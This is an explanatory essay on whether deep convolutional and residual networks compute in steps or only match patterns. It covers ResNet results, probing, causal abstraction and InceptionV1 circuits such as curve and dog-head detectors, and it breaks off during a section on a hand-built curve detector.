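# Do Deep Convolutional Networks Compute in Steps or Only Match Patterns? Intermediate Layers and the Role of Depth in Residual Networks

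## Convolutional networks, residual networks and the question about them

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly for images, whose layers apply the same small filters at every position of the picture. Deep ones pass an image through tens or hundreds of layers before giving an answer. The people who build these networks know exactly what arithmetic each layer performs, but much less about what it accomplishes. They disagree about whether the middle layers work something out in steps that a person could follow or only compare the image with more and more learned patterns.

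### What a convolutional layer does

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour image). A filter is a much smaller grid, often 3×3, of numbers called weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation.

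For example, a filter whose three rows all read −1, 0, 1 can be applied to a small grey image whose rows all read 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, so that the left half is dark and the right half bright. Over the leftmost patch, every pixel is 0, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, each row of the patch reads 0, 0, 10 and contributes 10, so the sum is 30. The next patch, with rows of 0, 10, 10, also gives 30. The last patch is uniformly bright, so the −1 and the 1 cancel and the sum is 0. The output row is therefore 0, 30, 30, 0. It is large at the boundary and zero in flat areas, however bright they are. On a mirror image, with the bright half on the left, the same filter gives −30 at the boundary.

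The network then applies an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit) to the sum, which replaces every negative number with zero. The −30 becomes 0, so the filter now responds only to dark-to-bright edges. Without a nonlinear operation such as ReLU, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one convolution with a bigger filter, and extra layers could not compute anything that a single layer could not.

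A layer applies many filters to the same input. The output of one filter across all positions is a channel, and researchers often treat a channel as a single neuron. Each filter in the next layer spans all the incoming channels, so with 64 channels, a 3×3 filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. A filter in the second layer can therefore combine, for example, a vertical edge at one position with a horizontal edge just above it.

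The grid also shrinks with depth. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, and average pooling takes the mean. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time, which halves the grid's width and height.

Filter width, stride and depth determine a unit's receptive field, the part of the input image that can affect it. In the first 3×3 layer, the field is 3 pixels wide. A unit in the second layer draws on a 3×3 patch of first-layer outputs, so its field is 5 pixels wide, and each further layer adds 2. At that rate, a network would need 112 layers for one unit's field to span an image 224 pixels wide. Shrinking the grid makes the field grow much faster, because one step on a halved grid covers two pixels of the original. In general, a layer with filters of width *k* widens the field by (*k* − 1) times the product of all earlier strides.

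### ImageNet and the textbook account

The standard test for such networks in the 2010s was ImageNet classification. The 2012 version has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, with 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 more for validation. The network's last layer gives each class a score. Top-1 error is the share of pictures whose highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share whose correct class is not among the five highest-scoring. The filters are learned in training, not designed by hand. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that raises the correct class's score.

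In the textbook account, the layers of a trained network respond to a hierarchy of features: edges and bars in the first layers, then textures and parts such as wheels or ears, then whole objects. The idea comes partly from neuroscience, where neurons in early visual areas have small receptive fields and respond to edges, while neurons further along respond to shapes and objects. The hierarchy also suggests a role for depth, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) took as their starting point in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*: deep networks combine low-, middle- and high-level features, and stacking more layers enriches these levels.

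If that were the whole story, adding layers to a good network should help, or at worst do no harm.

### The degradation problem

Kaiming He and colleagues, then at Microsoft Research, found that adding layers to "plain" networks, which only stack convolutional layers, raised the error past a certain depth. On ImageNet, a plain network of 34 layers did worse than one of 18. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in 10 classes, a plain network of 56 layers did worse than one of 20, and one of 110 layers had an error above 60%.

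The deeper networks had higher error even on the training pictures, so the cause was not overfitting, in which a large model memorises its training pictures and then fails on new ones. This is odd, because a 34-layer network could match the 18-layer network by copying its weights and having the 16 extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Training did not find that solution or anything as good. He and colleagues called this the degradation problem.

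The cause of this training failure is less settled than many summaries suggest. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), for instance, repeats the common explanation that the training signal vanishes or explodes as it passes back through many layers. He and colleagues thought vanishing signals were an unlikely cause in their own networks. They used batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values during training, and checked that the backward signals kept a healthy size. Training for three times as long did not fix the problem. They guessed that deep plain networks may converge exponentially slowly, and left the cause to future work.

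### The residual block

Their remedy was to change what a group of layers has to learn. In a plain network, a group of layers turns its input into a new output from scratch. In a residual network (ResNet) the group computes only a correction, and the network adds this correction to the input:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the activations entering block $l$, and $F_l$ is typically two 3×3 convolutions with a ReLU between them. A shortcut, or skip connection, carries $h_l$ around the convolutions and has no weights. If the incoming activations are 2, 0 and 5 and $F_l$ computes 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3, the block adds them and outputs 2.1, 0.4 and 4.7. If a block has no useful change to make, training can push its weights towards zero so that the input passes through almost unchanged. This is far easier than training a stack of convolutions to reproduce its input.

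Writing the equation out for many blocks in a row gives

$$h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1}),$$

a running sum that every block reads from and adds to. Researchers now call this sum the residual stream. The 2015 design departs slightly from the formula, since it applies one more ReLU after each addition. He and colleagues returned to the point in 2016, and, as the online primer *skip connections* recounts, showed that keeping the identity path exact steadies both the forward pass and the training signal.

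Addition requires that $h_l$ and $F_l(h_l)$ have the same shape. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Residual networks*, give about the simplest design that meets this condition, for images of handwritten digits. It has one convolution, a row of blocks that preserve the grid size and number of channels, an average pool and a final scoring layer. Larger networks arrange their blocks in stages, and all blocks within a stage share the same resolution and number of channels. Between stages, the grid's height and width halve and the number of channels doubles, so the shortcut has to pad the old activations with zeros or convert them with a 1×1 convolution.

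The 34-layer ResNet has four stages. The receptive fields below follow from the filter sizes and strides that He and colleagues list.

| Part of the 34-layer network | Grid at the end | Channels | 3×3 layers | Receptive field at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution and max pooling | 56×56 | 64 | none | 11 pixels |
| Stage 1 | 56×56 | 64 | 6 | 59 pixels |
| Stage 2 | 28×28 | 128 | 8 | 179 pixels |
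| Stage 3 | 14×14 | 256 | 12 | 547 pixels |
| Stage 4 | 7×7 | 512 | 6 | 899 pixels |

The input picture is 224 pixels wide, and the receptive field passes that width at the 17th layer, early in stage 3. A pixel at the edge of the field can influence a unit through only a few paths, so these widths are upper limits on what matters in practice. Still, half of the network comes after a central unit can draw on essentially the whole picture, so the main purpose of those later layers is not to widen the view.

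### What the shortcuts changed

For their main comparison, He and colleagues built plain and residual networks with the same layers and number of weights, so only the shortcuts differed. The networks' top-1 errors on the ImageNet validation images were as follows.

| Depth | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the shortcuts barely changed the final error, although the residual network trained faster. At 34 layers, they reduced the error by 3.5 percentage points. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had a lower error than the 18-layer one, on the training images too.

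With the obstacle gone, the group trained networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers, using a three-layer block that needs less computation. These networks had top-1 errors of 22.85%, 21.75% and 21.43%, against 24.52% for the best comparable 34-layer version. The gains shrank with depth, and going from 101 to 152 layers lowered the error by only about a third of a percentage point. An ensemble of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

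On CIFAR-10, the test error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% in the best run with 110. Then He and colleagues tried 1,202 layers. Training went smoothly and the training error dropped below 0.1%, but the test error was 7.93%, worse than with 110 layers. They blamed overfitting, because the network had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 training images.

Kaiming He and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer responded. Layers in residual networks generally gave smaller responses than their counterparts in plain networks, and the more layers a residual network had, the less each one changed the signal. The researchers took this as support for their design, since it suggested that the useful corrections are small. The result also fits poorly with the textbook hierarchy of edges, parts and objects, because each layer in a hundred-layer network makes only a small change to the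 same running sum.

### Readable algorithms or "massaging"

That tension came up in a short exchange in 2020. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an older image classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. They claimed that people can read meaningful algorithms from its trained weights, such as how a later layer assembles a car detector from wheels and windows. Hubinger, in an AI Alignment Forum post of the same title, recommended the article as a source of concrete, testable claims about neural networks.

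Some of the replies discussed how far such readings could go. One participant brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Anyone can predict a cell's next state, but there is no obvious way to predict its state a million steps later without running the whole simulation. Another answered that a trained network differs from an arbitrary computation because it has picked up structure from the world, which is full of regularities that people can understand. A third worried about the weights left over once researchers had explained 95% of them. Someone suggested testing this by rebuilding the understood part independently and measuring how much performance was lost.

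One commenter, who had not yet read the article, wrote that the power of residual networks (ResNets) counted against its claims. To this commenter, very deep networks with residual connections suggested a continuous "massaging" of the data rather than a "human-friendly decision tree", in which each answer determines the next question.

The objection has some merit. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so the circuits that Olah and colleagues describe in detail come from a kind of network to which the argument does not apply. They also reported finding detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in a 50-layer ResNet, but they called this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns only early features. It is also hard to believe that each of the last 51 layers of a 152-layer network adds a step worth naming. Iterative refinement is a more formal version of the massaging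 idea, in which successive blocks improve one estimate. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* reports that residual networks do this and also learn new representations.

But the comment conflates two questions that can have different answers. One is whether intermediate layers compute in steps, so that later operations use earlier results and could not work without them. The other is what added depth contributes.

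Small changes do not rule out steps. Suppose block 3 adds a weak signal for "wheel here" to the residual stream, block 7 adds one for "window above", and block 12 reads both and adds "car". Each correction may be tiny compared with the rest of the stream, so the stream would seem to drift smoothly from block to block, even though block 12 depends entirely on the other two. He and colleagues measured layer responses, which show how large the corrections are but not which later blocks use them. Large changes don't guarantee steps either, since a plain network that rewrites its activations at every layer might only be matching bigger and bigger templates. The decision tree was the commenter's standard, not that of Olah and colleagues, whose circuits are weighted sums of features and can be graded to any degree.

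The 2015 experiments show that extra layers help once shortcuts are in place, but not how they help. Going from 18 to 34 layers adds blocks, but it also adds weights and doubles the arithmetic. The extra blocks might build new features, sharpen existing ones, or supply more routes through the network. The shortcuts may also do more than make training easier, which is how He and colleagues explained their benefit. *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (2025) argues that shortcuts change the set of functions a network can represent, and reports that networks with both long and short routes beat networks with only long ones even when the two kinds train about equally well.

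## What separates computation in steps from pattern matching

"Steps" and "pattern matching" are loose terms, and people in this dispute use them differently. A small puzzle helps to define them. Given two pairs of inputs, each input 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the inputs are equal within both pairs or different within both. The answer is yes for 0, 0, 1, 1, where each pair has equal inputs, and for 0, 1, 1, 0, where each pair has different inputs. It is no for 0, 0, 1, 0, where only the first pair has equal inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this task as its main example. Psychologists give versions of it, with shapes and faces, to children and animals as a test of abstract thought.

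### Four procedures

A template matcher stores one pattern of weights $w_c$ for each possible answer $c$. It multiplies the pattern with the input, number by number, and adds up the products and a constant:

$$\text{score}_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$$

The procedure picks the answer with the highest score, and it cannot determine whether even a single pair of bits matches. The score for "match" minus the score for "differ" has the form $w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + b$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two bits. This difference must be positive for 0, 0 and for 1, 1, and adding those two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. It must be negative for 0, 1 and for 1, 0, which gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$. The two inequalities contradict each other, so no weights work.

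A bag of local features cuts the input into patches $x_p$, scores each patch separately and adds up the scores:

$$\text{score}_c(x) = \sum_p g_c(x_p)$$

The function $g_c$ can be very elaborate, but it processes one patch at a time and ignores the patch's position, so shuffling the patches leaves the total unchanged. If the patches are the two pairs, $g_c$ can recognise a matching pair, but the sum still can't give the right answer in every case. Suppose a matching pair adds *m* to the total for "yes" and a differing pair adds *d*. The total must be positive when both pairs match (2*m*) and when both differ (2*d*), so *m* and *d* must both be positive. Then *m* + *d* can't be negative, as it must be when only one pair matches.

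A lookup table stores an answer for every input and returns `T[x]`. For the puzzle it needs 16 rows, and it is always right.

A multi-step computation works out intermediate results and then operates on those:

```
b1 = same(a1, a2)
b2 = same(a3, a4)
answer = same(b1, b2)
```

The last line cannot run until the first two have finished. This program is also always right, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from the table. But the table grows much faster than the program as inputs are added. For 40 inputs chained together in the same way, the program needs 39 comparisons and the table needs about 1.1 trillion rows. A complete table for 32×32 colour images, with 256 levels per colour value, would have roughly 10 to the power 7,398 rows.

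### Four tests for a step

Suppose someone proposes that a network solves the puzzle in steps and that a certain group of its activations holds `b1`. Four tests bear on the claim:

- Reading: an observer can recover the intermediate result from the activations.
- Changing: setting it to a different value changes the output in the way the proposed procedure predicts.
- Removing: without it the later operation fails, so that operation depends on it.
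- Extending: the same procedure carries over to inputs that need more steps.

These overlap with three conditions that Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry the information, the system must use it, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. If `b2` reads "differ" when the pair matches, the program's final answer should be wrong in exactly the way that mistake implies.

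The tests need a fixed definition of one step, because without it almost any computation passes. Even a single 3×3 filter would pass, since its nine products are intermediate results of a sort and its sum depends on all of them. For a convolutional network, the natural step is one weighted sum followed by ReLU.

By that criterion, a single edge filter is a template matcher, because it performs one operation and has no intermediate result to read.

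The car detector that Olah and colleagues described is a harder case. It responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. A toy version would be

$$\text{car} = \text{ReLU}(\text{wheel below} + \text{window above} - 1.5)$$

If each part scores 0 or 1, the detector requires both, because one part alone gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, and both together give 0.5. If 1.5 were replaced with 0.5, either part would be enough, even with the same weights on wheels and windows. Real scores also vary continuously, so an unusually strong wheel signal of 2 would activate the original detector without any windows. Whether such a unit computes "wheels and windows" or just adds up evidence for cars therefore depends on the number subtracted and the range of the scores, which the label "car detector" doesn't specify. With suitable numbers, the detector passes the first three tests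 and is a short computation in steps. The extending test doesn't apply, because recognising a car takes the same number of steps for every picture.

The giant lookup table with perfect accuracy does not compute in steps. Its address is the whole input, so an observer can work out any fact about the input from it, including whether the first pair matches. But the table does not use that fact to produce its answer. It has no intermediate result to change or remove, and it gives no answer for an input it does not contain.

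### Steps that people cannot follow

In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Running this rule for a million generations is plainly a computation in steps, and it passes every test for one. Anyone can read generation 500, flip a cell in it and work out what should follow. Each generation depends on the one before, and the same rule works equally well for two million generations.

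Whether people can understand it is less clear. Distant generations are hard to predict, as a participant in the 2020 exchange noted, but Life has many known stable and moving patterns that make parts of a grid easy to predict. The Hashlife algorithm runs much faster by storing what happens to recurring regions.

SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. It processes the file in blocks, with 64 rounds of bit-shuffling and addition for each block, and each round depends on the result of the one before. It passes all four tests as easily as Life does. Although its designers published every operation, the values halfway through do not stand for anything, and the designers intended there to be no shortcut to the result. Someone who had only the weights of a network that computed SHA-256 would probably never find a useful description of its middle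 layers.

"Multi-step" and "interpretable" are therefore separate properties, and all four combinations occur.

| | People can follow it | People cannot follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Several steps | The three-line program for the puzzle | SHA-256 |
| One step | An edge filter | A giant table with no regularity in its entries |

The forum commenter contrasted "massaging" with a "human-friendly decision tree", which are in opposite corners of this table. A residual network could instead compute in long chains of steps that nobody can read, or be a readable sum of simple patterns.

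### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

Reading is the easiest of the four tests to run, and researchers usually do it with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer. If a probe can predict from layer 20 whether a picture contains wheels, that doesn't show that the network has worked this out by layer 20 or that it goes on to use it.

Information that a probe finds in a layer may have been there before training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports probes on untrained networks, whose weights are random. Some of the images showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier, identified the large letter and the small one with over 60% accuracy, against 4.3% for guessing. On an untrained 50-layer ResNet, accuracy was about 25%. Random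 filters scramble an image without destroying its content, and a probe can learn to recover some of it. A probe's accuracy on a trained network therefore means little without at least a comparison to an untrained one.

A network may also contain information that it does not use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them, to count black shapes. They compared probes with activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one image's run into another's and checks whether the answer changes. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing shapes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers the probes did poorly, yet copying one shape's activations from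 a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The pattern held over 20 pairs of images. This was one model on artificial pictures, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of the mismatch preliminary, but one clear case is enough to show that a network does not necessarily use the information a probe can read from it.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a starker contrast in Qwen3-VL-8B, a much larger model of text and images. It looked for directions in the model's activations that distinguish two kinds of task. One direction had a very strong effect on the model's output but identified the task only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, whereas directions picked at random identified it 82.5% of the time on average.

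### Causal abstraction

Some researchers want more than readable features. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes Olah's hope for something like reverse compilation, which would turn a network into human-readable code, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel. In the comments, Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, gave a working definition under which such a translation is faithful if it can replace the original network with no effect on final accuracy. Daniel Filan objected in a later review that finding human-like concepts in a network does not show how the network constructs them.

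Goh's definition compares only final results, and the 16-row table and the three-line program could replace each other under it. Causal abstraction asks for agreement on the inside as well. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed it into a general theory that covers activation patching, circuit analysis and many other methods. Call the network $L$ and the algorithm $H$. An intervention $i$ overwrites some of the network's activations, and a map $\omega$ translates it into an intervention on the algorithm's variables. A second map, $\tau$, translates the network's state into the algorithm's state. The network implements the algorithm if

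$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. In other words, overwriting the network's activations and translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network by hand that meets this condition for the puzzle. Its first layer has two neurons for each pair, and for the first pair they compute ReLU(*a*1 − *a*2) and ReLU(*a*2 − *a*1). Both are 0 if the pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it differs, so together they correspond to `b1`. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair's neurons hold 1 and 0, the second pair's hold 0 and 0, and the network answers no. On 0, 0, 1, 1, the first pair's neurons hold 0 and 0. Copying those two values into the first run should have the same effect as setting `b1` to "match" in the algorithm, which changes the answer to yes,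 and the network's answer does change to yes. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and they score a proposed correspondence between a network and an algorithm by the share of swaps after which the two give the same answer.

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own group of neurons. In a network that had learned the puzzle from examples, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched `b1` and `b2`. After rotating the layer's activation space, they found that each variable matched directions spread over many neurons. This kind of mapping between activations and variables is called an alignment map.

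*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under matched interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable sits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. For example, SHA-256 is a perfect abstraction of a network that computes SHA-256, but it does not help a reader understand the network. Causal abstraction is a standard for claims about a network's steps, and whether people can follow those steps is a separate question.

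### The triviality problem

The definition does not limit alignment maps to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, given certain conditions. Mainly, different inputs must never produce identical activations at any layer, every possible output must still be reachable from each layer, and the network must be big enough to hold the algorithm's variables. If every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from them and select whatever activations lead to the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the theory attributes to the network.

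Their experiments went further than the theorem by also matching algorithms to networks that could not do the task. On a version of the puzzle, a flexible map reached over 80% agreement with a network with random weights. They repeated this with language models on the task of working out who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. On this task, agreement was perfect for models with random weights.

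Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that almost any physical object implements almost any program if the rules of translation are loose enough. David Chalmers answered that the object's parts must also mirror the program's causal structure. The 2025 theorem is troubling because causal abstraction already includes that requirement.

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the language-model experiments of Sutter and colleagues, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only once training had finished, and their scores roughly followed the model's real skill. But nobody has a principled argument that networks store everything linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes do not. Simple maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject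 of a sentence is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1) and has no outgoing connections. A second direction, *n*, controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A researcher might propose that the variable of interest lies along the diagonal between the two. A feminine source sentence and a masculine base sentence with the same *n* differ by 2 on the gender neuron, so swapping the diagonal component moves the base from (−1, *n*) to (0, *n* + 1). This shifts the verb direction, so gender seems to control the verb even though the model never uses the gender neuron.

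Sutter and colleagues found the same thing when the proposed variable was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a natural guess is that it computes a "carry the one" variable. Using a linear map, they found a direction that changed the tens digit just as a carry should. But when they deleted the two-dimensional space containing that direction, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. This small drop is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on that direction to add, but they acknowledge that it isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

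Another reply is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself, and they never agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex probe.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that implementation in this minimal sense is easy to achieve, but hold that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing pairs and then comparing the results, the same method should work with arrows. The flexible maps look much worse by this standard. When the 2025 study used one set of names to train the map and another to test it, agreement was low. Their reply seems the best, because it prevents the map from succeeding by memorising answers. It is also close to the extending test and has the same weakness when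 applied to image classifiers, because their ordinary task doesn't come in longer versions.

### If stacked pattern matching is computation

One could also argue that matching patterns on top of patterns is computation, which would dissolve the dispute. The Game of Life is a good example. Each generation applies a 3×3 filter, with 0.5 in the centre and 1 everywhere else, and a cell is live in the next generation if its sum is between 2.5 and 3.5 inclusive. A live cell scores 2.5 with two live neighbours and 3.5 with three, a dead cell with three scores 3, and every other case falls outside the range. Yet patterns in Life can act as wires, logic gates and memory, so a large enough grid can in principle run any computer program. The hand-built network for the puzzle is a smaller example, since it stacks weighted sums to get an answer that no single weighted sum can give.

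This argument seems right, and if so, "it only matches patterns" is no objection to deep networks in general. The dispute is then about how much a particular network uses its stacked layers. A classifier with 50 layers may still behave much like a bag of local features if its later layers mostly add up what earlier layers found. Or it may rely on a chain of three or four dependent operations and use its remaining layers for adjustments. If a network applies each layer once, its depth sets only the maximum length of such a chain, so a network with 152 layers could not simulate a million generations of Life one at a time.

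Researchers can measure how long such chains are and whether the arrangement of parts affects the result, and they don't always need an alignment map to do so. The weights between two detectors determine how the later one uses the earlier one's output. Olah and colleagues therefore proposed testing whether someone understands a circuit by checking whether they can predict what will change when they edit its weights.

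## Circuits read from the weights of an image classifier

To predict what an edited weight will do, a researcher has to know what the weight connects. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours working this out for InceptionV1, which Google researchers designed in 2014, and drew three general claims from the work. They claimed that features, which are directions in a layer's activation space and often just single neurons, are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. They also claimed that weights join features into circuits, which people can understand too, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

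### Reading a neuron and its weights

InceptionV1 has three ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine wider ones, which each run filters of several sizes side by side. That makes 12 layers before the final scores, counting each wide layer as one.

The researchers first work out what a neuron responds to. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, so whatever appears in the final image is there because it excited the neuron. They compare this image with the ImageNet photographs that excite the neuron most. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes a neuron in the seventh layer that responds strongly to photographs of dog heads. The image made from noise combined a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which suggests that the neuron responds to dog heads rather than only to snouts or to a kind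 of fur that grows only on heads.

The researchers then look at the weights, which form a small grid for each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. With a 5×5 filter, the grid has 25 numbers, which show where in the patch the earlier feature excites the later neuron and where it inhibits it. Olah compares this to reading a program whose variable names are missing. Once someone has filled in `is_wheel` and `is_window`, the line that computes `is_car` begins to make sense.

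This makes two of the four tests for a step unusually easy. A neuron's value before ReLU is a weighted sum, so raising an earlier activation by 1 changes that value by the weight at that position, and removing the activation subtracts its whole contribution. Anyone who has the weights can therefore work out the changing and removing tests on paper, but only for the effect on the next neuron. Measuring effects on the network's final answer still takes an experiment. In the wide layers the sums are approximate, because a 1×1 convolution comes before each larger filter and the researchers multiply the two together, which ignores the ReLU between them. As with the toy car detector, the extending test doesn't apply to any of the four circuits below.

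### Curves

Ten neurons in the fifth layer respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations, apart from some gaps that other neurons help to fill.

The circuit behind the curve detectors starts with Gabor filters in the first layer. These have parallel bands of positive and negative weights and respond to an edge at one angle. They usually come in pairs, with one filter the negative of the other, and some second-layer neurons add the two together. If one filter's weighted sum is *g*, the result is ReLU(*g*) + ReLU(−*g*) = |*g*|, so these neurons compute a union of the two cases and respond to an edge whichever side is darker. Third-layer neurons respond to lines and tiny curves made of edges placed end to end. The fourth layer has early curve detectors, and the fifth has the full ones.

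The last of these connections, from early curve detectors to full ones, is the easiest to read. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the 5×5 grid trace the curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at successive points along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so their activity lowers the later neuron's response. The operation is a spatial arrangement with inhibition. It resembles a conjunction (an "and") because a strong response needs most of the pieces, but it is graded, since a flattened or broken curve still gets a weak response.

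For the reading test, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) focused on one of the ten neurons. Without seeing the neuron's activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. Nearly all the strongest activations were for curves, but most of the weak ones, which are far more common, were not. When the researchers weighted each image by how much it contributed to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. Some of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

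Drawn curves gave clearer results, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. But barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations, so "curve detector" describes the neuron's usual behavior but doesn't hold for every possible image.

### Texture boundaries

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes an unexpected family of 15 neurons in the fourth layer. They respond when one side of an image patch has a fine pattern and the other side is smooth. A typical example is the feathers on a hummingbird's head against a blurred background.

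The weights into these neurons come mostly from two groups in the third layer, one for fine textures and one for smooth areas. Simplified, a detector for "fine on the left, smooth on the right" is

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{fine}_{L} - \text{fine}_{R} + \text{smooth}_{R} - \text{smooth}_{L})$$

A patch with the same texture on both sides gives 0. The correct arrangement gives 2, and its mirror image gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0. This is the same calculation the edge filter used to get 30 at a dark-to-bright boundary, but applied to maps of texture instead of brightness.

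The network has to compute the maps before it can compare the two sides, because no single weighted sum of pixels can detect fine texture in general. A patch of fine stripes and its negative, with dark and bright swapped, have the same texture. But if brightness is measured from mid-grey and a filter's weighted sum is *s* for the first patch, it is −*s* for the second. Both patches can score above a threshold only if the constant the filter adds to the sum exceeds that threshold, and then a blank grey patch would count as finely textured too.

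The researchers tested the two groups with artificial textures at many angles. One group responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, almost regardless of angle. This is good evidence that the detectors' orientation comes from how the weights arrange the two groups, not from the groups themselves.

In the fifth layer, these detectors mainly support neurons that detect object boundaries. One such neuron, for vertical boundaries, has positive weights for high-low detectors of both polarities, so it takes another union, responding whichever side is smooth. It also adds evidence from edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Other neurons give the same detectors negative weights, so a change of texture counts against a region being one continuous object.

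### Dog heads

ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 uses many neurons to recognize them. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit through four layers. In the first three, separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads and inhibit each other. In the fourth, a neuron combines the two pathways and responds to a head facing either way.

An idealised version, with *L* and *R* as the evidence for each direction, is

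$$\text{head} = \text{ReLU}(L - R) + \text{ReLU}(R - L)$$

The hand-built network for the matching puzzle compares a pair of bits with these same two operations, so no single weighted sum can replace them. Equal evidence for both directions cancels out. A detector that only counted eyes, fur and snouts would respond more strongly to a jumble of left-facing and right-facing parts than to a proper head.

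The size of the negative weights determines how closely the real circuit matches this. If inhibition is at half strength, two conflicting signals of 1 leave 0.5 in each pathway, and the total is 1, the same as for one clean signal. The circuit would then compute an ordinary "or". Olah and colleagues say only that the real circuit has some properties of an exclusive "or", and that more direct routes carry information about eyes and fur to the head neurons without passing through the left and right pathways.

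The weights also depend on position. For one pair of neurons that responds to a head with a neck, the weights from the head detectors are positive only on the correct side. In the final union, the excited areas extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snout ends up in the same place for both.

Olah reports a removal test in which researchers deleted the detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. This is the failure we would expect from the description of the circuit. It also shows that the detector affects the network's final answer, which the weights alone could not establish. A full test would also check that left-facing animals were unaffected.

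### Cars

The car detector is in the eighth layer. Its largest weights connect it to three neurons in the seventh layer, which detect windows, wheels and car bodies. Its output rises with how strongly these parts appear together in the expected arrangement, so an upside-down car should score lower than the same car upright.

Olah and colleagues were surprised to find that the next layer, the ninth, has no pure car neuron. The car signal goes instead to several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The researchers suggest that this saves neurons, since later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together. But it also produces polysemantic neurons, which are much harder to interpret because they respond to unrelated things.

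### A curve detector written by hand

If the researchers understood the curve circuit, they should have been able to build one without training. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt. Chris Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an artificial network with hundreds of neurons over five layers. He set the weights from the researchers' account of the algorithm and did not copy them from InceptionV1.

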